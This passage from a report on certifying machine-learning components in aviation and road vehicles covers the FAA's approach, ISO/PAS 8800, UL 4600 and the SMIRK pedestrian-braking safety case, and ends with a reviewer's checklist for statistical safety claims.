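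The FAA, by contrast, has started with individual applications and left general standards for later. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, summarises the agency's 2024 roadmap, which favours using existing certification processes, starting with low-criticality uses, and keeping trained models fixed in operation. The summary mentions no required statistical bound.

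They also describe how the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on a way to certify a neural network. The small network replaced a computationally heavy algorithm and recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, who decides whether to follow them. The function is DAL D. Collins documented the network's operating conditions, its training data and test results showing that it met its requirements. The agreement is a useful precedent for the kinds of evidence involved, but a pilot has much more time to reject a bad altitude recommendation than to correct a wrong steering command near the edge of a taxiway.

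### Road-vehicle standards

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It extends the car industry's safety standards to AI-based components. Developers who follow it write an assurance argument that covers safety requirements, datasets, testing and monitoring after release.

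UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, is organised around the safety case. It lists topics the case must address, requires independent assessment, and calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the claims remain true in use. For example, if a claim depends on the detector missing at most 1% of pedestrians, an indicator could track misses that another sensor reveals.

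Neither document sets a universal failure rate or a number of failure-free miles. A statistical bound can serve as evidence under both, and the developer has to justify the target as well as the method. This flexibility suits products as different as delivery robots and lorries, but it relies on the assessor to notice when a developer has chosen an easy target.

### The SMIRK safety case

Complete safety cases for learned components are rarely published. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2023), by Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, is an exception. SMIRK is a demonstration system that brakes automatically for pedestrians in a simulator. When its radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network acts as a guard and rejects images unlike the training data. The researchers published the software along with the safety case, so others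 can inspect the argument and look for flaws.

One safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine-learning components from safety requirements through data and training to deployment. Its operating domain is very small, with one pedestrian on a straight rural road in good conditions, which makes the claim of coverage much easier to defend than it would be for a city street.

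The requirements for the network include detecting at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m. To limit consecutive errors, 99% of five-frame sequences must also contain no more than one frame in which the network misses a pedestrian.

The second requirement is stricter. If the network missed 7% of pedestrians and the misses were independent, 4.2% of sequences would contain two or more misses, well above the permitted 1%. To meet the limit, the network could miss at most about 3.3% of pedestrians, or about 1% if every miss lasted for many frames. The sequence requirement therefore accounts for persistent errors. Showing at 95% confidence that 99% of sequences pass would take 299 sequences without a failure, each from a separate approach to a pedestrian.

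The title's conclusion applies to the simulator. SMIRK's training and test images come from the same simulated world, so the claim that the environment hasn't changed is true almost by construction. A real car would need new evidence for that claim, because it would encounter rain, crowds and people pushing bicycles. SMIRK is most useful as a worked example of connecting the requirements, data and tests of one component, and its developers present it as a demonstrator, not a product ready for the road.

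### A reviewer's checklist

EASA's 2026 conference paper suggests questions that authorities can put to applicants, for example what a system should not be used for and how the evidence connects to the safety assessment. For a camera-steered vehicle with a statistical bound, a reviewer could ask:

- What counts as a failure, how long is a run, and where may it start?
- How severe is the worst realistic outcome at this site, and does the target use the same unit as the bound?
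- Who drew up the list of conditions, and what share of recorded operation falls outside it?
- How many independent runs do the test images come from, and who checked the labels?
- How many versions of the network did the engineers try on this test set?
- Does $\alpha$ cover every state, condition and repeated test, including errors that never occurred?
- Are errors more common straight after another error than the model assumes?
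- Do whole runs, with the network steering, agree with the calculated failure rate?
- How much may the surroundings change before the bound lapses, and who would notice?
- How often does the guard miss the network's worst errors, and how often does it stop the vehicle needlessly?
- Which failures could affect both the network and its backup?
- Which assumptions have no measurement behind them, and what would the risk be if each were false?
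- After a change to the network, camera or controller, which tests will the engineers repeat?
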